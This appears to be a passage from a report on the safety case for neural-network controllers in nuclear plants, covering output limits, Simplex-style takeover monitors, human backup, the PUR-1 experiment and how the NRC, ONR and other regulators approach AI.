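General Design Criterion 24, the US rule on separating protection and control systems, allows them to share a sensor if the rest of the protection system would still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence after the shared component failed. With four level channels, one of which also supplies the control system, a false high reading in that channel could cause an upset and remove one vote for a trip. If a second channel then failed at random, the remaining two would be enough for a two-out-of-four vote. Some plants also give the controller the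 median of three readings, so that one wrong sensor cannot move the valve.

These measures protect against one bad sensor, but not against a technician miscalibrating all of them in the same way. To protect against that error, the protection system also needs to trip on another quantity, such as coolant temperature or pressure. A network can make this harder. A conventional feedwater controller typically uses the level, the steam flow and the feedwater flow, while a network trained on twenty sensors may share most of its inputs with the protection system, including those meant to provide diversity.

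### Limits on the output

Suppose a complete loss of feedwater lowers the level by one percentage point a second. A network that can shut the valve could bring the level from 50% to 25% in 25 seconds. If a simple device limits the network's trim to 2% of full flow, the level can fall by only 0.02 points a second, and reaching 25% takes 1,250 seconds, or almost 21 minutes. The ordinary controller should have made up the difference long before then, provided its level sensor works.

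A limit like this is the usual basis for claiming that the plant can tolerate anything the network does. Adelard gives several ways to impose one. The output format may allow only a fixed set of values, conventional software or hardware may cap the output, or a physical stop may prevent a valve from moving too far. A physical stop is the easiest to justify because it contains no software. Any such limit has to lie outside the network, and the operator has to qualify it for its role in the safety case.

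Limiting the size of the output is not always enough. Adelard warns that a network can be so sensitive to noise that its output oscillates while the true signal is constant. A trim that jumped between +2% and −2% every second would stay within its limits but wear out the valve. Also limiting the rate of change to 0.1 percentage points per second would make each full swing take 40 seconds.

Limits that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. Cutting feedwater by 2% may be harmless, and so may raising steam production by 2%, but doing both doubles the shortfall. For a network with ten trims, engineers could check all 1,024 combinations of upper and lower limits, which is enough if the effects simply add up. If the effects interact, the worst case may lie between the limits, and engineers need a fuller analysis.

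Tighter limits reduce what the network can contribute. Adelard points out that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be equally safe in the network's place. Therefore, to meet the ALARP test, the owner still has to show that the network does the job better than conventional equipment would.

### A simple controller that takes over

A design called Simplex gives a network more freedom. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s for control software that was too complex to verify. The complex controller normally runs the plant, but a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still recover the situation. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls had a backup based on the simpler control laws of the older 747.

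In the feedwater example, the ordinary controller can serve as the simple one. Suppose the owner removes the 2% limit, so that the network can shut the valve. The monitor checks the level every half-second, and the ordinary controller needs 10 seconds to reopen the valve, during which the level may keep falling by a point a second. To avoid a trip at 25%, the monitor has to switch at or above

25 + 1 × (0.5 + 10) = 35.5%.

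The designer would add one margin for sensor error and another because cold feedwater collapses some of the steam bubbles in the boiling water, so the measured level can dip before it rises. If the two margins total five points, the threshold rises from 35.5% to 40.5%, and the network may act freely only while the level is above that. With the 2% limit back in place, the same calculation gives 25.2% before margins, so a tighter limit lets the monitor intervene later.

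Real plants have many variables, so the switching point becomes the boundary of a region. Let x be the list of deviations from the normal operating point, such as the errors in level, pressure and flow. For a plant that a linear model describes well, engineers can often find a matrix P such that

V(x) = xᵀPx

always decreases while the simple controller is in charge. They then choose a number c small enough that no state with V(x) ≤ c is unsafe. From any such state, the simple controller brings the plant back without crossing a safety limit. The monitor only has to calculate V and switch early enough that it never exceeds c. The proof depends on the plant model and the simple controller, and would be the same for any network.

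Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied a similar idea to the university's research reactor in the 1980s, well before anyone used the name Simplex. Their supervisory program let a controller keep withdrawing a control rod only as long as reversing the rod could still stop the power from overshooting its target.

Aviation has a standard for this pattern, ASTM F3269, where it is called run-time assurance. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. A safety monitor watches the controlled system and the "complex function", and a switch hands control to a recovery function when necessary. Developers need strong evidence for the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, but weaker evidence is enough for the complex function. A nuclear applicant could cite the standard as good practice from another industry,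 but would still have to qualify those three parts under nuclear rules.

The takeover does not have to be extremely reliable. In the feedwater example, the network added 0.9 upsets a year. If the monitor and the simple controller prevent 99 in 100 of these, the total falls to 0.109 a year and unprotected upsets fall to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, close to the level without the network. That requires a pfd of only 10⁻² for the takeover, which a few hundred failure-free tests could support. The owner then has to justify a modest claim about simple equipment instead of a claim about the network that nobody could justify. But if the network, the monitor, the simple controller and the trip all rely on the same level sensor, a wrong reading can make them all fail together.

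### Whether the monitor could do the job alone

Adelard argues that a conventional monitor can seldom catch every wrong answer from the network, because if conventional equipment could work out the correct output for every input, the owner would install that equipment instead.

Simplex avoids most of the difficulty because its monitor checks whether the plant can still recover, which is much easier than finding the best feedwater flow. In design work, the gap in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it can be even wider. A network might propose 1,000 ways of arranging fuel in a core, and the owner could still use the network if 999 were poor, as long as an ordinary physics program could identify the good one. Adelard thinks such uses may be justifiable even if the network has a very high failure rate.

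The argument that a good enough monitor would make the learned component unnecessary is much harder to answer for a protection system. To catch missed trips, the monitor would have to determine when the reactor needs a trip, which is the protection system's whole job.

A network could still add to a conventional protection system if it were able to start a trip but not block one. If it missed an accident, the plant would be no worse off than without it. Adelard warns, however, that extra false trips could cancel the benefit. A network that runs every 50 milliseconds produces about 630 million answers a year. If its errors were independent, keeping false trips to one in ten years would require the chance of a false trip signal to be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per answer. The actual requirement would be easier, though still demanding, because real errors tend to come in runs and a designer could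 require the signal to last for a second before it counts.

### Errors that pass the checks

Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for a learned component. An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the range the network was built for. A health monitor uses signs from inside the network, such as a confidence score. A behaviour monitor checks the output, or the resulting state of the plant, against fixed limits.

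Checking each sensor against its own range is easy, but twenty individually normal readings can form a combination that is absent from the network's training data. Programs that try to recognise unfamiliar combinations rely on the same data, so they have the same gaps, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on such programs. Health monitors have a similar weakness because they depend on the network they are checking. Disagreement within an ensemble can be a useful warning, but the members may also agree on a wrong answer.

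A behaviour monitor that checks only the output can't detect a wrong answer that looks reasonable. If the fuel-margin network from earlier sections estimates 20% when the true margin is 5%, the monitor would accept the estimate because 20% would be normal on another day. In its route map, Adelard therefore grades the risk of a learned component partly by how detectable its failures are. For a component with a significant effect on safety functions, the risk is medium if conventional monitors or people would easily detect a failure, and high if they would not.

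In a control system, a wrong output that looks plausible eventually affects the plant. If the trim is too low, the water level falls, and a monitor on the level can respond even though the trim looked normal. Adelard expects this kind of monitoring, which reacts only after the plant has changed, to be the only kind available for a network that plans long sequences of actions across several systems, since nobody could decide in advance whether each plan was safe. Such monitoring is good enough if the plant can recover faster than harm develops. It fails for actions that are harmless at first and hard to reverse, such as draining a tank that the plant will need an hour later.

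Monitors can also intervene when nothing is wrong, because a network may find a good but unconventional plan whose first steps look like a failure. The designer has to keep the network inside a region where the plant is safe and the network works well, and both boundaries are hard to draw when there are many inputs. If the region is too small, the simple controller will be in charge so often that the network adds little benefit.

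### People as the backup

If no conventional system can do the network's job, Adelard expects a person to take over when the network fails. It describes three arrangements, in which the person orders each task the network performs, approves its important decisions, or supervises it and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers approval the most realistic for nuclear plants, with the person ordering each task in more critical uses or during a network's first period in service.

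A supervisor needs enough time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. With no limit on the feedwater network, operators would have 25 seconds before a trip, but the slowest crew in the Turkey Point simulations needed more than three minutes to start the equipment it was missing. With the 2% limit, operators would have almost 21 minutes, enough to make them a credible backup. Whether manual action counts in a D3 analysis also depends on whether operators have enough time.

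Having time to act does not help if operators see no reason to. Adelard notes that people may carry trust earned on easy cases over to hard ones. Suppose a network gives bad advice once in 1,000 times. If operators catch nine errors in ten, bad advice gets through once in 10,000 times. If they grow complacent and catch only half, it gets through once in 2,000. A better network could make operators more complacent, because those who rarely find an error have less reason to look for one.

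People can also trust a network too little. A leak detector that gave one false alarm a week, in a plant with one real leak every ten years, would produce about 520 false alarms for each real one. Operators would have good reason to ignore it.

Adelard thinks operators need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools, to judge the network's answers. But if the network does the task every day, they lose practice. An owner may also have bought the network to employ less experienced staff, who are the least able to find its mistakes. In the worst arrangement, the person is what Adelard calls a "liability sink", there to take responsibility for errors they could not realistically detect.

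Better design can reduce these problems. Operators need independent readings and a quick way to disconnect the network and return to conventional control. Adelard treats limiting the harm from an error as a separate step from explaining and correcting it, so operators can disconnect the network first and leave the diagnosis to engineers.

The roles can also be reversed, so that an operator makes the decisions and the network flags any that differ from its own output, with the operator keeping the final say. This should reduce mistakes in monotonous work, unless operators begin to rely on the network to catch their mistakes.

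### Accepting the risk for a greater benefit

Adelard's remaining claim is that a network may be worth its risk because it reduces other risks by more. It could do this by performing a function that nothing else can, performing an existing function better, or automating work that is dangerous for people.

The benefits of automation are the easiest to measure. Suppose a worker receives a radiation dose of 2 millisieverts each time they inspect a room. A robot guided by a neural network could do the inspection instead, but if it gets stuck, someone receives 10 millisieverts retrieving it. The average dose per inspection falls to 0.5 millisieverts if the robot gets stuck on one job in twenty, but rises to 2.5 if it gets stuck on one in four, and workers would then be better off without it. Adelard advises that the comparison include the danger of recovering from a failure as well as the failure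 itself.

Better control of a reactor is much harder to demonstrate. Suppose the feedwater network reduces upsets from 0.1 to 0.07 a year. Distinguishing the expected difference from chance at 95% confidence would take roughly 500 reactor-years with the network and another 500 without it. A simulator could supply evidence sooner, but only about upsets that engineers know how to simulate.

The ALARP test also requires comparing the network with other ways of reducing the risk, including a better conventional controller. Adelard doubts that a small improvement on some inputs would be enough if the network also introduced significant new ways to fail. The claim is therefore strongest where people now do dangerous work, and weak where a control system already performs well.

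### What stood behind the controller at PUR-1

The best recent example of confinement on a real reactor is an experiment at PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor. Idaho National Laboratory announced the experiment on 13 July 2026. In September, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) described it as the first time in the US that engineers had experimentally adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time.

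The team added a reinforcement learning model to a conventional control loop, so only part of the controller was learned. Idaho National Laboratory says the model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics, while Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as simulating the physics. Neither account specifies how much of each rod movement the learned model determined, so the experiment does not show that such a model can control a reactor alone.

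The hardware probably provided protection beyond the reactor's own safety systems. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate test rig in the reactor pool with its own auxiliary rod, probably the one used in the experiment. The rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, and a motor moves it to make small changes in the number of neutrons. The digital twin, a computer model that follows the reactor in real time, can send commands only to this rig. Data from the reactor's own control equipment travel out through a one-way link, so the twin can't move the three ordinary control rods.

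This is close to Adelard's claim that the plant can tolerate any failure of the network. The rod's weak physical effect limits what a wrong command can do, much as the 2% limit does for feedwater. Controlling a power plant would be a harder test, because a useful network there would have to move valves or rods that significantly affect the plant.

Shared sensors remain a problem even with the one-way link. Theos and colleagues use the reactor's own neutron detectors to measure the effect of the auxiliary rod. If the protection system uses the same detectors, a false reading could cause errors in both the controller and the trip. This hardly matters with such a weak rod, but the same arrangement in a power plant would need the kind of analysis that the feedwater sensors needed.

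Researchers have gone further with fusion. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory tested a machine-learning framework called PACMAN in five experiments on a real fusion device. The plasma, or hot gas, can become unstable within a few thousandths of a second, so people set the goals and the software makes the rapid decisions. No operator could take over in that time, so any backup has to be automatic. A fusion reaction dies out when its plasma escapes control, though it may damage the machine, whereas the fuel in a fission reactor keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling.

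## What nuclear regulators have said about AI

As of early December 2026, neither the NRC nor ONR appears to have issued binding rules specifically for learned components or approved such a component for a safety function. The official documents so far are a review of existing rules, a joint statement of principles, research by consultants, and a report on discussions with industry. None of them commits a regulator to accepting or refusing an application. The view in these documents that existing frameworks can already handle AI seems to conflict with the view, also in them, that methods for showing AI to be safe are still immature.

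### The American review of more than 500 guides

In June 2023 the NRC began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. It published the results in October 2024 and concluded that the framework was "generally sufficient", though some areas might need clarification or more guidance.

The Southwest Research Institute, a contractor, did the work. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its researchers began with the guides, which are often more detailed than the regulations. For each guide, they asked whether someone could use AI within its scope, whether it was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave a reviewer enough help to evaluate the AI. They found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight groups.

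| Subject | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Manual actions | Guides assume that a person does a task that AI could do |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance for judging calculations that use AI |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes may leave out AI systems and their particular risks |
| Control-room habitability | Guides aim to protect people, but an autonomous plant would mainly need to protect equipment |
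| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work; this group has the most guides |
| Safety-related software | Guides are adequate for AI as well as other software, but may need supplements |
| Radiation safety | Guides reserve certain tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn if AI takes over some controls, or when it should hand back control |

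The regulations themselves raised fewer problems. Most require an action without specifying that a person must perform it, and most let applicants choose their calculation methods. The exceptions are the rules on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), which call for physics-based models with particular attributes. An applicant who trained a neural network to imitate a cooling simulation and wanted to use it for the official safety analysis would therefore face a conflict with the rules as well as a lack of guidance.

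This kind of review can find wording that AI would contradict, but not whether an applicant could meet the remaining requirements. The finding on safety software has this limitation. A guide may contain nothing that excludes a neural network, but the standards behind it call for developers to trace requirements through to code, which they can't do for behavior learned in training.

The researchers recognized that AI needs extra evidence. They recommended general guides on data quality, tests that cover rare events, fail-safe design, and documentation of computations and predictions. They also wanted the NRC to study other federal agencies' work and run a pilot on a technology the industry was likely to use. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* names the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible sources of ideas.

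### Guidance first, new rules later if at all

In February 2025 Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, described the regulations as "fairly flexible enough" for AI (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). In September he presented an NRC working group's advice on addressing regulatory gaps (Dennis, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, 2025). The group considered nine options. Its four least preferred were to revise the guides one by one, rely on AI standards from professional bodies, start a new rulemaking, and make no changes.

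The NRC group considered the rules flexible enough but still preferred some form of new guidance, such as a technical report, interim guidance for reviewers, or one AI guide for all subjects. It wanted each technical area to choose the form that suited it, beginning with the areas where AI would be used first, such as online monitoring of equipment. Dennis added that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

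Since then the agency has worked through an example with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, machine-learned condition monitoring, which looks for early signs that equipment is failing. The agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a review of the draft report in March 2026. Dennis expected the work to give reviewers options for evaluating various uses. Condition monitoring is a sensible place to start, but a method that works for advice to maintenance staff may be far too weak for a protection system.

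The NRC held its seventh AI workshop on 15 September 2026. Participants discussed the agency's own uses of AI and its progress on regulatory and technical questions. The NRC ran it as an information meeting, so it was not a forum for decisions. In early November, the achievements that the agency listed in the NRC's *Super Intelligence* were a steering committee, the workshop and a strategic plan, with no new guidance for applicants. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September. NRC pages now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call AI, and the technologies are the same.)

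### A grid of consequence and autonomy

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the British and American nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. The paper sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. It is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of an AI system would not bind the other two.

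| Effect of a failure on safety or security | AI assists people's decisions | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal or none | Region 1: more freedom to deploy | Region 2: the owner must keep the model maintained and control changes to it |
| Potentially significant | Region 3: people must check outputs rigorously before using them | Region 4: the AI must work properly, or more robust equipment must make up for its failures |

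Regions 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether anyone has time to check an output before it takes effect. The fuel-margin network belongs in region 4 if it trips the reactor, but it would belong in region 3 if an engineer used it to help choose trip settings, because the engineer would have weeks to check the result.

However, having time to check does not guarantee that anyone will find the error. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that AI systems at several reactor sites could suffer a common-cause failure. A design tool that miscalculated a trip setting could put the same mistake into a dozen plants, and separating the four channels within each plant would not prevent it.

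An AI application can also matter more to safety than it appears to. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses a plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection system faces more demands. The AI has increased the plant's reliance on safety equipment without being connected to any of it.

### What the three regulators would keep

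In much of the joint paper, the regulators argue for using established engineering principles. Designers should choose the simplest technology that will do the job, because its failures are easier to understand. In many applications, this may mean putting simple equipment beside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. In others, AI may be the wrong choice because it would complicate a straightforward system. The regulators also expect diversity, redundancy and separation to still apply, so that safety does not depend entirely on any one element.

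No specific standard exists for an AI system that advises control-room operators. The plant's owner could start with the standards on control rooms, software and safety classification, identify the parts that don't fit the system, and manage the remaining risk another way. This procedure is reasonable, but the owner would learn what evidence is missing without learning how to produce it.

The regulators doubt that testing alone could provide significant assurance for most AI systems, and they state that "no method exists" to quantify an AI component's failure probability. The second claim is too broad for a small frozen network with a narrow task, because statistical testing can set an upper limit on its failure probability if the test demands are realistic. The claim is much fairer for systems whose inputs and correct answers nobody can define well. In their paper, the regulators propose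 getting the required integrity from the architecture around the AI. They expect AI to be very challenging to justify where failure would have very serious consequences.

### Four stages for British plants

Adelard built on this grid in its March 2026 route map for ONR. The route map is a consultant's research, so its ratings and stages are proposals, not ONR policy. One table rates the risk from autonomy as low for AI that informs or advises, medium for AI with limited control, and high for fully autonomous AI. The other combines the effect of a failure with how easily people or conventional monitors would detect it.

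| Effect on safety functions | Failures easy to detect | Failures hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Significant | Medium | High |

The ratings are relative, and Adelard notes that even an advisory system could be high-risk if it misled operators about a critical decision. The second table also leaves out how often the AI fails, so a network that misses one demand in ten gets the same rating as one that misses one in 10,000. The tables can help a regulator decide what to examine most closely, but they can't establish that a system is safe enough.

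Adelard then proposes introducing AI in four stages, starting with simpler and less critical systems.

| Stage | Examples | Main argument for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance needs, sorting alarms, chat assistants | Failures cannot interfere with safety functions |
| 2. Safety-related, with a risk that the wider system can limit | Limited control within hard limits; a trip function with a conventional or human backup | Limits, monitors or backups deal with failures |
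| 3. Safety-related and hard to limit | An autonomous system with a safe state, where simpler rules can veto a network's output | The plant can tolerate or recover from failures |
| 4. Safety-critical but tightly constrained | None given | The benefit justifies the remaining risk, which is ALARP |

The fuel-margin network's trip function is in stage 2 largely because it has a conventional backup. If the network were the plant's only means of tripping the reactor, it would be in stage 4, and there would currently be no good way to justify it.

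Adelard expects research on the gaps to take one to two years. It would expect the first low-integrity systems to be accepted within one to five years, and critical uses, such as AI in control rooms, to become justifiable in three to ten. It judged that the industry was still early in the research phase. If these periods are counted from 2026, critical uses could be justified between 2029 and 2036, though Adelard says the pace depends on how much the industry wants them and how quickly the research goes.

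The route map also suggests considering a replacement for production excellence and independent confidence building, in which the applicant would make more detailed claims about particular properties of the system and support each with evidence. This would be a major change to British practice. An applicant could argue directly that, for example, a network's output can never exceed a limit, without first showing that the network was developed much like ordinary software. But for a protection network, the change would only reorganise the argument, because the applicant would still need evidence about accidents missing from the training data.

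### The British sandbox

In 2024, American companies asked the NRC to consider regulatory sandboxes for AI, in which regulators and companies discuss a realistic proposal before anyone makes a formal application. ONR had already piloted one in 2023, and it ran a larger one from September 2025 to March 2026. Participants in the larger one wrote mock safety arguments with three main claims: that the requirements are good enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

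ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two cases, both using frozen networks trained on labelled images. The first is inspecting welds for defects such as pores and incomplete fusion. One network would sort radiographs (images of the inside of the weld) into those with defects and those without. Another would identify which defects need action. A radiographer would review the radiographs with actionable defects but only a sample of those the AI had cleared.

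The target is a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. A developer could show this with 29 defective welds if the network found them all, according to the formula for failure-free tests. That number is practical even though good manufacturing makes real defects scarce. The target is modest, however, since a network that only just met it would miss one defect in ten. If the radiographer rechecked 5% of cleared films at random, 19 in 20 of those defects would remain undetected. The network might also miss the same kind of defect on every weld. The safety argument would therefore have to rely heavily on the plant's other layers of protection.

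The training and test sets contained no images of normal welds, so the results would provide little information about how often the network raises a false alarm. ONR treats the balance between false alarms and missed defects as a decision the owner must make in the requirements, because false alarms cause extra work and missed defects create safety risks.

The second case covers two jobs in waste management. In one, a network would outline drops of radioactive sludge in a video, and established algorithms would estimate how runny the sludge is from the drops' changing shape. An operator would then decide how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to get at least two drops right in every set of three. Using three drops should help with chance errors, but less with poor lighting or unfamiliar sludge, which would affect all three.

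In the other job, a network would pick out particular waste items by sight and a conventional gamma detector would check them. The network currently detects about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process has had no cases of waste going to the wrong place. If the detector checked only the items that the network picked out, it would catch false alarms but not missed items, so the owner would need another check for those. The potential savings make the work worthwhile, as the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million across its sites.

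ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing regulation, but left open whether the finished systems could meet the safety requirements. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

### Technical findings from the sandbox

ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will need its own evidence framework, in proportion to the AI's role and risk. It found narrow networks easier to assess than general-purpose AI, partly because a person can check a marked defect on a radiograph more easily than the varied outputs of a generative model. It also warned that failures are hard to identify when requirements are incomplete, because the risk assessment then lacks a clear reference point.

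Owners who buy AI need enough expertise to judge it, and ONR found that this expertise is currently limited in the nuclear sector. Owners remain legally responsible even if a supplier withholds data. ONR shares Adelard's concern about operators losing skills. It also expects owners to reassess an AI system before using it for a new application, as they would other purchased equipment.

ONR wants owners to assess the effect of a change and repeat the relevant work, but it does not think every change requires complete revalidation. This is compatible with Adelard's advice to rerun all tests after retraining, because many changes are smaller than retraining. Moving a camera, for example, might require only image quality checks and a sample of the earlier tests.

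The sandbox also supports starting cautiously. An owner could begin with strict controls, measure how often the AI makes each kind of error, and relax the controls that prove unnecessary. This suits waste sorting, where a plant may handle thousands of items and people can recheck them. It would work poorly for a reactor trip, because real demands are too rare to measure error rates.

ONR concluded that Britain's outcome-focused framework is well suited to AI, and its report also describes the framework as better able to accommodate new technology than rules-based systems. The sandbox is weak evidence for that comparison because it covered four applications, none of them a protection system, and did not test the same proposals under American rules.

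### International standards and a Chinese proposal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot license reactors, but its publications help national regulators develop a common approach. ONR describes the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) as a broad introduction to current uses, data, explainability and the management of AI over its lifetime. As of April 2026, the agency was preparing another document on safety and security.

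Much of the material an applicant would have to adapt comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The joint paper lists IEC 60880 for the most important software, IEC 62138 for less important software, and IEC 62566 for programmable chips, all of which cover conventional technology. It also lists ISO/IEC 5338, which adds AI-specific processes to ordinary software and system life cycles but is not specific to nuclear plants. CNSC, ONR and NRC thought nuclear AI standards were unlikely to be ready soon.

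Chinese researchers have proposed a much larger role for AI. On 17 July 2026 they presented a road map for using it throughout the life of ADANES, an accelerator-driven nuclear system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences is developing. The reactor is subcritical, so it needs neutrons from a particle accelerator to sustain a chain reaction. Switching off the accelerator stops the reaction, but the fuel still needs cooling.

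The Institute of Modern Physics' *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) sets out five layers: shared data, models of the physical system, control, coordination between AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The designers want to combine data with physics-based models and expert knowledge, partly to deal with the unpredictability of black-box AI. If the last layer means networks would keep learning while in control, it would conflict with the British and American preference for fixed, approved software. The facility meant to verify the technology is still under construction. Because the road map comes from the developers, it is not evidence of what China's nuclear regulator would accept.

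### How both views can be true

ONR itself holds both views. In its sandbox report it supports the existing framework, but in its summary of the 2026 research it says that nobody has yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. These views are compatible because the framework sets out what an owner must demonstrate, not how to demonstrate it. The duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable applies to a neural network without any change in the law, but the owner may still lack adequate evidence that the duty has been met.

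How much this matters depends on what the component does. For a maintenance tool, the owner mainly has to show that errors won't reach or overburden safety equipment. For a feedwater network with a 2% limit, most of the evidence concerns the limit and the equipment behind it, which engineers already know how to assess. In both cases, the owner can make a good argument without knowing much about the network. For a network that is the only means of tripping the reactor, the framework gives the regulator grounds to refuse approval but isn't sufficient to support granting it.

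The Southwest Research Institute considered American software guides adequate for AI, while Adelard found that training removes much of the evidence that software standards rely on. Adelard's view is more convincing for protection software because Adelard considered whether a developer could produce the evidence, as well as whether the wording allowed AI. A framework without agreed methods also puts a heavy burden on the first applicants, who have to propose the evidence and persuade the regulator that it is the right kind.

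Despite the lack of methods, ONR reports early signs that a suitable architecture could allow an adequate demonstration of safety for some systems containing AI. A formal assessment of a real system would be much better evidence than another review of the rules. ONR plans to revisit the weld and waste projects in early 2027, when it may become clearer whether either is close to applying.
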